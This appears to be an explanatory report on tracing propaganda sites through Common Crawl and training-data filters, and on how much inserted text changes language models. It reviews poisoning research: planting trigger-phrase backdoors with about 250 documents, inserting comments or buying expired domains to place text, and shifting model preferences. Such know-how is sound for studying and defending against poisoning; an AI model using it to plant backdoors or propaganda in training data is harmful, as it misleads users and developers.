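In September 2025, a query cost at most about $1.50 per monthly crawl, and most cost much less. The "warc" condition restricts the count to pages that loaded successfully. Without it, the count would also include failed requests and robots.txt files (a site's instructions to crawlers), which Common Crawl stores separately.

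A count of zero can have several causes. The crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site whose robots.txt blocks it will be missing, and some servers block it without notice. Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) describes a table that records such blocks for each site. The crawler may also not have visited the site. Common Crawl's Nagel replied "Definitely not" when Kempf (2021) asked, in *Is there an easy way to get a count of URLs*, whether the archive covered the whole internet.

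### Repeated copies

One article can appear in many rows of the index because the crawler may save the same address again in a later crawl, or twice in the same one. Common Crawl calls each saved copy a capture, and counts captures, addresses and contents separately.

The query above counts "versions" by checksum, a short code that the archive calculates from everything the server sent. Two captures share a checksum only if they are identical to the last character, so this test misses many repeats. In an example from Common Crawl, its crawler saved the organization's "Get Started" page twice in October 2025, two days apart, once with "www" in the address and once without. The two records have nearly the same length but different checksums. A changed date or advertisement would also give a news article a different checksum. In *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, Nagel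 considered near-duplicates a more important problem than exact duplicates.

Comparing web addresses catches more of the repeats. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,000 state media articles whose addresses appeared more than once in training corpora. In 59% of cases the extracted text was identical, and the rest differed only slightly in headers, footers or layout. Keeping one copy per address shrank the English part of the dataset from 79 million articles to 21 million, so each address had appeared almost four times on average.

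Some of DFRLab's figures are hard to interpret because the same page can be counted once for each crawl that saved it. DFRLab counted nearly 10,000 pages from Doppelganger's outlet RRN in Common Crawl's 2023 data, and Common Crawl released five crawls that year. The total could represent nearly 10,000 different pages saved once each, or about 2,000 pages saved in every crawl.

DFRLab also found one RT article, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times in 2023. There were five crawls that year, so at least one must have contained four or more copies. The article may have been available at several addresses, or the crawler may have fetched the same address repeatedly.

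It is best to report both the number of distinct texts an organization has placed in the archive and the total number of captures. The first count measures how much different material the organization has there. The second matters for training because some corpora keep the repeats. FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article saved in ten crawls could appear in it ten times.

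### Opening a sample

A row in the index shows that the server sent something, but not whether it was an article. Each row gives the capture's file, position and length, so the investigator can download and read that capture without downloading the rest of the crawl.

The news pages of the Chinese Glassbridge network reached the archive as empty shells. The same domains also host press releases, which the crawler saved in full because their text is in the page itself. One of them advertised a documentary about the Iraq War by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. A count of Glassbridge's rows would combine empty shells with readable state media, so the investigator should sample each page design separately.

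If an investigator opens 60 captures at random from 40,000 and 15 contain no article, the best estimate is that 30,000 of the captures contain articles, with a 95% interval of about 26,000 to 34,000. If all 60 contain articles, the share of all captures without one is probably below 5%, by the rule of three. DFRLab describes spot checks of Glassbridge pages but none of Pravda pages, so its Pravda total may include home pages and lists of headlines.

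### Pravda's 40,000 pages

DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in November 2025. It attributes the growth partly to the site's sitemap and suggests that the crawler had begun ranking the domain higher.

Part of the increase may come from the network's move onto a single domain, since DFRLab's chart appears to cover only that domain. If Common Crawl saved English pages at an older address, the figure of 37 excludes them. Searching for the older addresses too would show how much of the growth is real.

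The audit doesn't state whether 40,000 is the number of pages in one monthly crawl or the total over all crawls so far, but its wording suggests the total. DFRLab writes that the pages "had been archived" by November 2025, and gives the earlier 37 as the number "across the entire Common Crawl archive". An investigator could check this by running the query on the November 2025 crawl alone.

Pravda's share of a crawl depends on whether its 40,000 pages were all in one crawl or built up over several. The November 2025 crawl contained 2.29 billion pages (Ostendorff, Stewart and Çelikkanat, 2025, *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*). If all 40,000 were in that crawl, they made up about 0.0017% of it, or 0.002% using the usual round figure of two billion. If they built up over the twelve crawls after November 2024, the average crawl added about 3,300 of them, or 0.00015%. Dividing the running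 total by the size of one crawl would then exaggerate Pravda's share about twelvefold.

Both shares are tiny, but large for a single domain. In *How to build a subset of CommonCrawl dataset?* (2022), Nagel explains that the million domains with the most captures account for 70% of a monthly crawl. If that share held in November 2025, those domains averaged about 1,600 pages each, and the other 36 million or so averaged about 19. Even at 3,300 pages per crawl, Pravda's domain would be among the million with the most captures.

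The investigator can also compare the archived pages with everything the site has published. DFRLab found that the number of pages in the English site's sitemap was growing much faster than the number in the archive, which suggests that Common Crawl has saved only a minority of the articles. To measure this share, the investigator should look up each sitemap address in the index. Dividing the two totals would be less accurate because the index also contains duplicates and pages that aren't articles.

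Common Crawl warns that only some sitemaps are accurate. For sites without an accurate one, it points to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, a July 2026 paper by three of its engineers, which treats successive crawls as partial samples of a changing set of pages. The approach resembles capture-recapture, which estimates a population's size from the overlap between samples, and it can fail in a similar way. If the crawler tends to fetch the same well-linked pages every month, two crawls will overlap too much and the method will underestimate the site's size.

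### Shares by language

An organization's share of the whole crawl is a poor guide to how a model will answer a question in a language with few web pages. State media are a good test of this because they are real institutions with known addresses and large archives.

Li and colleagues began with State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by how far a government controls them. They used a language model to generate a likely web address for each outlet, then checked the results by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses. They searched for these in FineWeb, which covers English pages from 2013 to 2025, and in FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to 2024. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Counting each page address only once would reduce the total by about half.

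State media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. The Uyghur share is high partly because the corpus has only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so fewer than 30,000 state media pages made up that share. State media supplied only 0.2% of the 636 million Chinese pages.

The same effect would apply to a synthetic organization. The last two rows of this table suppose that somebody added 40,000 pages in the language concerned and that all of them survived filtering:

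| Compared with | Pages | Share of 40,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Common Crawl has saved since 2007 | more than 300 billion | about 0.00001% |
| Twelve monthly crawls | about 28 billion | 0.00014% |
| The November 2025 crawl | 2.29 billion | 0.0017% |
| Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2 | 2.1 million | 1.9% |
| Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 | 166,000 | 19% |

The figure for the whole archive comes from beSpacific's *Common Crawl*, which reposts the organization's description of itself.

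State media can supply a high share of a language's pages without propaganda dominating the language. They also supplied 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic pages, all from broadcasters that the database considers independent. The label "controlled" can mislead too. In 2025 the database reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled. The agency accounts for about 9 million of the dataset's English pages, more than all Russian outlets combined. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty also publishes in Belarusian, so some of the "controlled" Belarusian pages may come from an American broadcaster that criticizes the Belarusian government.

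A group of outlets can also gain share without adding any pages. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages grew from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the jump from about 60% in 2024 mainly to independent publishers that started blocking crawlers. If the controlled outlets' page count had stayed the same, independent pages would have had to fall by almost 90% to produce that jump. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. A synthetic organization's share could rise in the same way if real news sites block crawlers and it does not.

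In English, at least, Russian state outlets that publish under their own names have put far more text in the archive than Pravda has. The dataset contains 8.26 million English pages from these outlets, about 200 times the 40,000 that DFRLab found for Pravda. Much of this difference comes from the dataset's longer period of twelve years, but its yearly average of about 690,000 pages is still 17 times Pravda's total. The gap in raw crawls is probably wider, because Li and colleagues counted pages after FineWeb's filters had removed many, while DFRLab counted before any filtering.

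### Shares by topic

Most of a crawl is irrelevant to any given political question, so an organization's share of the whole crawl can understate its share of the relevant documents. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name.

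The same state text was therefore two to fifteen times as common in documents on these subjects as in the corpus overall. That factor wouldn't apply to Pravda, which publishes on different subjects in many languages, but it shows why a 0.002% share of a crawl is not enough reason to dismiss the network.

The index has no column for topics, so the investigator has to search the extracted text of a crawl for keywords. The organization's share is then its number of pages on the topic divided by the total number of pages on that topic. If a crawl has 50,000 pages about a disputed event and the organization published 2,000 of them, its share is 4%, even if it also published 38,000 pages on other subjects. Measuring an unrelated topic as well is helpful. Waight and colleagues used soccer and the weather, which the Chinese state has less reason to script.

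An investigator can get almost any share by defining the topic narrowly enough. If only one network carries a fabricated story, that network has 100% of the pages about it, even if there are only three. Investigators should therefore choose topics before seeing the counts, ideally from questions people really ask, and publish the number of pages along with the percentage.

Waight and colleagues also found that only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a search limited to official addresses would have missed the other 88%. This probably explains much of the difference between their 1.64% for Chinese and the 0.2% that Li and colleagues found by matching addresses, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, so the close agreement is partly luck.

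Searching for an organization's text instead of its addresses can find copies that the address list misses, but it can also overcount. Pravda's articles are mostly copies, so a search for their sentences would also find the originals and every other copy. That search would measure how far the message had spread, while a search by address measures what Pravda itself added.

### From the crawl to a developer's data

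DFRLab's Pravda counts support the claim that the pages were available to anyone who built a corpus from those crawls. DFRLab acknowledges that the counts don't show that any developer trained on the pages, but it introduces its audit with the broader claim that "LLM training data has already been compromised".

PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that an investigation by *The Atlantic* named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that the archive had enabled to train on news articles. To connect one of them with a particular Pravda page, an investigator would still need to know which crawls that company used and what it removed from them.

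Crawl dates can show that some models did not learn from an organization's pages. A model whose training data ended in December 2023 can't have learned from pages that the crawler first saved in 2025. For this reason, DFRLab could not properly test whether the Meta model it examined had memorized Pravda articles, most of which appeared after December 2023.

A count of zero also doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on an organization's pages, because many AI companies run their own crawlers. If one of those crawlers saved articles from the 37 election sites, for example, the copies would be in a private collection that outsiders can't search.

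## Estimating how many pages survive data filtering

Developers discard most of what a crawler saves before they train a model. If a crawler archives 40,000 pages, anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 might enter a training corpus, depending on the developer's filters and the pages themselves. An investigator can narrow this range by estimating how many pages survive each step of curation.

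### What each step removes

The Allen Institute for AI published counts for most of the steps in building the corpus for Olmo 3, its open language model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases:

| After this step | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Rule-based filters and language identification | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
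| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Selection by quality and topic | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The last figure may count some documents more than once. The paper describes it as a count of unique documents, but for some other sources, such as mathematics pages, the final mix lists more documents than the pool they came from.

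Text extraction removes menus, advertisements and code, but it can also lose information an investigator would want. *CORTEX* (2026) notes that Resiliparse, the extraction program used for Olmo 3, doesn't reliably keep details such as the publication date.

Rule-based filters discard pages that don't look like ordinary prose, such as those that are very short, mostly symbols or repetitive. Developers also use blocklists of web addresses, mostly to remove spam and pornography. The blocklist in *CuraWeb* (2026) left 94.5% of the documents it was applied to.

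Language identification uses a small classifier to sort pages by language. The Olmo 3 developers kept only English pages, so the Serbian Pravda portal could not have contributed Serbian articles to their web data, however many the crawler saved. The same articles could still enter a multilingual corpus.

Deduplication matters a great deal for organizations that copy. Exact copies are easy to find by checksum. To find near-copies, developers break each page into short overlapping sequences and compare the sets:

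similarity = sequences on both pages / sequences on either page

If two versions of an article have 500 sequences each and share 450, their similarity is 450/550, or 82%. From each group of near-copies, the Olmo 3 developers kept the one that the crawler had saved most recently. So if the crawler saved the Burke Institute's copy of a scholar's article after the original, the corpus would include Burke's page but not the scholar's.

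Another classifier scores each page's quality. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text used to train it were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions. The developers sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels per topic, then dropped the weakest pages and included the best ones up to seven times in the training data.

Some developers add synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases noisy web pages in cleaner prose. This is meant to improve the writing, and it usually keeps the facts.

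Other developers put these steps in a different order. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a pipeline that started with 248.4 billion documents and first removed 63.1% of them as exact copies. After its quality filters, 23.6 billion remained, or 9.5% of the original total. An investigator can't compare the removal rate of a single step across pipelines, because each step works only on what the earlier ones left.

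### Why a fake institute can pass

None of these steps checks whether an author or institution exists. Most examine a page's text, and a blocklist checks its URL. The prose on a page that Burke copied from a real scholar is the scholar's own, and the false byline adds at most one line.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a study of a service that opponents of AI use to feed deliberately erroneous text and code to crawlers. In a sample checked by hand, 66.5% of the code documents had defects. A public code filter still kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code. Text filters removed a larger share of the service's text, but because of its format, not its errors. The quality classifier from DCLM, another public corpus, scored 42.6% of the false text above its cutoff, but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

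Quality classifiers largely reward style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that a classifier meant to recognize educational pages responds to an encyclopedic style. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Pages from a fake think tank that are written like a real one's may well score higher than pages from a genuine village newspaper.

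Developers have a practical reason for not checking authors, since checking 252.6 billion documents at one second each would take about 8,000 years. They could check domains instead. *TildeOpen LLM* reports blocking known propaganda sites, for example, but blocking a site only works after somebody has identified it.

### From known sources to the open web

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could change a training dataset, which much of the early research on poisoning had assumed. They examined ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, which each user downloads separately. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, so anyone who bought those domains could have replaced the images. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets. They looked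 for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots that developers use for training. If a false edit is online when the snapshot is made, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they acknowledged that limits on editing would probably prevent anything on that scale. They recommended a delay or random order for Wikipedia snapshots and checksums for the image datasets. The maintainers of six of those datasets adopted checksums.

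The expired-domain method doesn't directly apply to Common Crawl, which stores the page itself and not just its address. Someone who buys a domain today can't change the copy the crawler saved last year, although the new owner's pages can enter later crawls.

Both methods also require knowing in advance which sources a dataset will use. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the pool for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies ordinary web pages and follows their text through the filters.

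### The HALFLIFE calculation

Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates an inclusion probability by multiplying three others:

P(included) = P(text can be placed) × P(captured | placed) × P(kept | captured)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. If an investigator measured each rate on all pages and multiplied the rates, a page that fails two filters would count as lost twice, and the estimate would be too low.

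Graf and colleagues applied the method to public comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of their own, then ran the pages through extraction and the Dolma 3 filters. Extraction captured 71.9% of the inserted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the rest passed quality scoring:

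P(kept | captured) = 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead. The published factors support 0.13%.

Even that estimate is probably too high, because 3.4% is the share of pages with comments, and strangers can post on only some of them. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. If that share applied to the main sample, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. The two samples don't match, however, since the appendix has more pages with comments than the main sample has pages in total.

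Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison assumes that somebody tries every page with a comment section, which would be about 78 million pages in a crawl the size of November 2025's (2.29 billion pages). The 0.13% is also a share of raw pages, while Wikipedia's percentage is a share of filtered ones.

Pages with inserted comments survived filtering at a rate similar to that of pages with their original comments (5.5% compared with 7.2%). Having a language model repeatedly revise the inserted comments using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve survival. Whether a comment survives therefore seems to depend mostly on the page it appears on.

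Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automated advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, mostly because the slots stay empty until a browser runs a script. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, they found no advertiser's words in the extracted text. But they left out sponsored articles, which publishers put in the page itself, so the result doesn't apply to paid placements such as the Godsin article that The South African ran as partner content.

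Rewriting removed backdoor trigger phrases much more often than it removed propaganda. A language model rephrased 300 documents containing claims that one company or product was better than its rival, and a second model found the claim still present in 65.3% of them. In a test of backdoor text, which depends on an exact trigger phrase, the phrase survived in only 6.7% of documents. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors but a poor one against propaganda, because a claim can survive a change of wording.

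Rewriting also makes contamination harder to find. An investigator who searches a finished corpus for an organization's exact sentences could miss a rewritten article that contains the same claim.

### Adapting the formula to an organization's own site

An operator doesn't need permission to publish on its own site, so the chance of placing text is effectively 1. What matters instead is how many of the site's pages the crawler saves:

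expected pages in the corpus = pages published × share crawled × share extracted × share kept

Suppose a site has published 200,000 articles and the crawler has saved 20% of them. That leaves 40,000 archived pages, the same number DFRLab found for Pravda's English portal. An investigator who starts from an archive count should leave out the first two terms, because the count already reflects them.

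The rest of the calculation depends heavily on the survival rate. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through their reproductions of three public pipelines. FineWeb's kept 8.7%, DCLM's kept 0.2%, and that of C4, an older corpus, kept 15.3%. Among pages identified as English, the rates were 33.2% for FineWeb and 46.8% for C4. The table applies a range of survival rates to 40,000 archived pages, on the assumption that extraction captures every article:

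| Assumed survival | Comparable published rate | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Raw pages in all languages, DCLM filters | 80 |
| 1% | All crawled documents, final Olmo 3 mix (1.2%) | 400 |
| 5.5% | Pages with inserted comments, Dolma 3 filters | 2,200 |
| 30% | Raw English pages, FineWeb filters (33.2%) | 12,000 |
| 46.8% | Raw English pages, C4 filters | 18,720 |

The middle row comes from the only study designed to measure inclusion, but it is a poor guide to an operator's own site because it covers comments on other people's pages. Filters accept or reject whole pages, and a comment is only a small part of the page it appears on, while an article on an operator's site makes up the whole page.

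The language step removed about 60% of the remaining pages in the comment study, but it should remove very few from an English-language portal. Without it, the survival rate would be 0.288 × 0.471, or 13.6%, which leaves about 5,400 of the 40,000 pages.

Deduplication, by contrast, could lower the estimate. It removed no pages in the comment study, which drew its sample from a single crawl. But the Olmo 3 developers compared pages across 104 crawls and found that 67% were exact copies. If two thirds of an organization's archived pages repeated other text in the corpus, the 5,400 would fall to 1,800. Many of Pravda's copies are machine translations, and comparing wording won't match them to the original, so it is hard to guess how many would survive.

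Survival rates also depend on the type of page. Zhang and colleagues ran genuine technical documentation through the same pipelines, and FineWeb's filters kept 0.3% of it while C4's kept 55.3%. Neither figure reflects whether the documentation was accurate, and a news site's figures could be just as far apart.

Pages on one site also tend to survive or disappear together. They share a template and a domain, so a single rule or blocklist entry can remove them all. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of blocking the domain, and 2,200 pages would survive otherwise. The expected number is 1,100, but the actual number would be either zero or about 2,200, so it is clearer to report the two cases separately.

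Finally, the page count and the training data have to cover the same crawl dates. Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024, so an estimate for it should start from the 37 Pravda pages that DFRLab found for November 2024 rather than the 40,000. At a 5.5% survival rate, about two of the 37 would remain.

### Replacing guesses with measurements

Several developers have released their filters, so an investigator can run an organization's archived pages through them instead of relying on a survival rate measured on other pages. If 60 of 400 randomly chosen pages pass, the estimated survival rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 18.5%. If the organization has 40,000 pages, about 4,600 to 7,400 would pass. This estimate covers every step except deduplication, which requires comparing the pages with the rest of the corpus.

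An investigator can search a public corpus directly for the pages. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a searchable index of FineWeb, built to find problematic content, and mentions Pravda as a reason for such searches. The version of FineWeb that Zhang and colleagues examined ends with crawls from June 2025, so investigators can't use it to check whether pages crawled later that year survived filtering.

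Zhang and colleagues checked their prediction against FineWeb. Some site owners trap AI crawlers in endless mazes of computer-generated nonsense, and two crawls from 2025 contained 36 pages from one such maze. The reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the maze's archived pages, which implies that about one of the 36 should be in the released corpus. The researchers searched the corpus for all 36 and found one.

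The match is encouraging but imprecise, because one surviving page in 36 is consistent with any true survival rate from about 0.1% to 14.5%. This is still a rare case in which researchers followed a particular page from a crawl into a released corpus, and it shows that even nonsense can survive filtering.

Graf and colleagues could not confirm their estimate in the same way because they never posted on live websites, where posting might have harmed the sites or their users. They simulated placement with saved pages and posted comments only on their own test sites. Real sites may have spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page. This affects the figure for comments but matters little for an operator's own site, where nobody is trying to block the text.

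The reliance on one pipeline matters for both, because Dolma 3's rate may not apply to other pipelines. *FLUX* (2026) calls the core design of existing pipelines "largely homogeneous", but pipelines with similar steps can have very different thresholds. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, C4's filters kept about 75 times as many raw pages as DCLM's.

The large commercial developers don't fully disclose their filters, so an estimate for one of their models should be a range based on several public pipelines. It should also note that the true number could fall outside that range because of the company's own filters.

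## Estimating how much the surviving text changes a model

An investigator can infer little about a model's behaviour from a count of surviving pages without knowing how much text it takes to change a model. Published experimental results on this appear to differ widely, largely because the experiments measure two different kinds of change.

The surviving text can create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, or it can cause a general shift in how the model answers ordinary questions, such as favouring one company or government. An operator who wants chatbots to repeat a narrative needs a general shift, because ordinary users won't type a secret phrase.

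### The 250-document backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (260 billion tokens for the largest), and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it.

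They tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of its output. An increase of 50 already meant that the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the backdoor failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked just as well in the largest model, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again when they planted a backdoor during post-training. In the post-training experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

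Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and the German backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They studied only a few simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more documents. Their claim that model size doesn't matter covers only the sizes they tested, up to 13 billion parameters.

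### From a backdoor to a belief

DFRLab's 2026 audit makes the common inference from this result that if 250 documents are enough, a modest amount of propaganda could change a large model's output. Graf and colleagues also use 250 documents as a benchmark for how much text must get through the filters, although their own training experiment measures a preference.

The main problem with the inference is competition from other text. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in only 250 documents in the corpus, and gibberish follows it in all of them. Adding a trillion clean tokens gives the model no examples of normal text after the phrase.

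Suppose that 250 documents make a false claim about a subject that 1,000 other documents describe accurately. The false documents are 20% of the documents on that subject. In a corpus 20 times as large, with the same mix of other text, 20,000 documents would be accurate and the same 250 false ones would make up 1.2%. This is a plausible reason to expect a fixed number of documents to be less effective at instilling a belief than at creating a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test it.

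The argument is weakest for invented events. If an operator makes up a scandal and nobody else mentions it, every document about the scandal repeats the claim, much as every document with the trigger contained gibberish. Teaching a model a fabricated story in a data void could therefore take far fewer documents than changing its general view of Ukraine.

### A direct test of preference

Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company to its rival, using three pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, put 40 into the training text and kept 20 for testing. The inserted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of training tokens.

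Graf and colleagues tested each model by comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no overall preference. The table shows the change in percentage points from a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs. They trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives the token counts in the second and third columns.

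| Parameters | Training tokens | Inserted tokens at 0.001% | Base model at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% | After post-training at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 26,000 | +3.0, +9.5, +18.6 | +1.8, +5.5, +7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 60,000 | +4.7, +16.0, +20.1 | +3.1, +5.3, +5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 104,000 | +6.5, +15.1, +19.6 | +4.2, +2.9, +4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 284,000 | +11.1, +17.6, +20.7 | +1.5, +2.7, +0.9 |
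| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 520,000 | +11.2, +18.7, +19.0 | +2.3, +3.3, +2.6 |

For the largest model, a share of 0.001% comes to 520,000 tokens, more than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Those 520,000 tokens make up roughly 10,000 short passages of about 50 tokens each. Since each run used only 40 different passages, each one appeared in training about 260 times.

The base-model results depend on the number of inserted tokens as well as their share of the training data. At 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as much inserted text. In some cases, models trained on similar amounts of inserted text shifted by similar amounts. For example, the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% was trained on 260,000 inserted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points, while the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% was trained on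 284,000 and shifted by 11.1.

The match isn't always that close. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 inserted tokens, while the largest model shifted by 11.2 points after 520,000. Larger models may also learn more from each passage, and the experiment can't fully separate that from the effect of the count. Still, the base-model figures support DFRLab's inference more than the competition argument alone would suggest.

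### What post-training leaves

Users rarely talk to a base model, though. Graf and colleagues gave every model the same post-training on chat and safety examples, with none of the inserted text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the highest rate, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, about 14% of its original size. In the smallest model, about 40% of the shift remained.

The small shifts that remain are probably not all noise, because all 15 post-trained models in the table shifted toward the promoted company. But the three models of each size share one clean model as their baseline, so this is weaker evidence than 15 independent comparisons would be. The table gives no margins of error, and for the largest model, a hundredfold increase in inserted text moved the result only from 2.3 to 2.6.

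The format of the text also mattered. The figures above come from passages formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the conversation labels, the largest base model still shifted by 18.2 points at the highest rate, but after post-training the shift was −0.3 points. This version is closer to articles from a fake institute, which also lack such labels, although it still consists of questions and direct answers.

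The experiment doesn't show that post-training makes contamination harmless. The preference may still be in the weights even though it no longer affects these comparisons. The largest model tested is also far smaller than commercial ones, and a company's post-training may include examples that strengthen or weaken a particular claim.

### The earlier result

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that a preference could survive post-training in larger models. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They tried to insert three backdoors and to change the models' answers to 100 comparisons. Fifty compared products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other 50 had a correct answer, and the poisoned text always gave the wrong one, for example that Mont Blanc is taller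 than Mount Everest.

After two stages of post-training, the models still consistently leaned toward the promoted answers. In the later experiment, Graf and colleagues found only a small remaining shift at 1.3 billion parameters. The two results need not conflict, because both shifts were in the same direction and the studies used different base models, training text and post-training.

The two experiments' poisoning rates also can't be compared directly, because Zhang and colleagues' 0.1% covered 100 comparisons, while all the poisoned text in each of Graf and colleagues' runs was about one pair of companies. If Zhang and colleagues divided their text equally, each comparison got about one million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. For a single belief, their 2024 rate is therefore closest to the lowest rate in Graf and colleagues' later experiment.

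The 2024 paper's often-quoted finding that poisoning can persist at 0.001% of the training data applies only to the backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tested changes in beliefs only at 0.1%. Even at that rate, another backdoor, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive post-training.

### How firmly a model holds a false claim

Both experiments trained models on invented text, but their tests recorded only which of two prepared answers was more probable, so they can't show that the models came to strongly favor the claims. If a model slightly favored "Renault is more reliable" before training and slightly favored "Citroen is more reliable" afterward, the test recorded a complete change. It recorded no change when an answer that was already more probable became much more so.

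An 11-point shift therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot would recommend Citroen to 11% more users. A chatbot might explain both sides or decline to choose, and the prepared answers included neither response.

The held-out questions used new wording, so they show that the models learned more than exact sentences. But they covered only the pairs used in training. A firmly held false belief should also affect related answers. A model that had really learned that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest should not rank Everest first in a list of the world's highest mountains, even after the user objects or supplies the correct heights.

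To test whether a model has learned a false claim, an investigator can ask four kinds of questions: the original question in new words, an open question that doesn't mention the claim, a question whose answer depends on the claim, and a follow-up that challenges it. A model that repeats the claim only in answer to the first kind has learned to associate it with a particular question. That may mislead a user who asks that question, but it is a much smaller change than a new belief about the subject.

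### State media and real models

The experiments so far used text that researchers wrote for the purpose. Waight and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, studied text that a real institution had already put into circulation. Their six studies support different kinds of conclusions:

| Study | Method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search an open corpus for Chinese state text | Direct evidence that the text is there |
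| 2 | Ask commercial models to complete state phrases | Indirect evidence that they trained on it |
| 3 | Train an open model further on state news | Causal, for that model and procedure |
| 4 | Ask commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Causal for the language of the question, but not for the reason behind the difference |
| 5 | Repeat study 4 with real users' questions | The same |
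| 6 | Compare 37 countries | Correlational |

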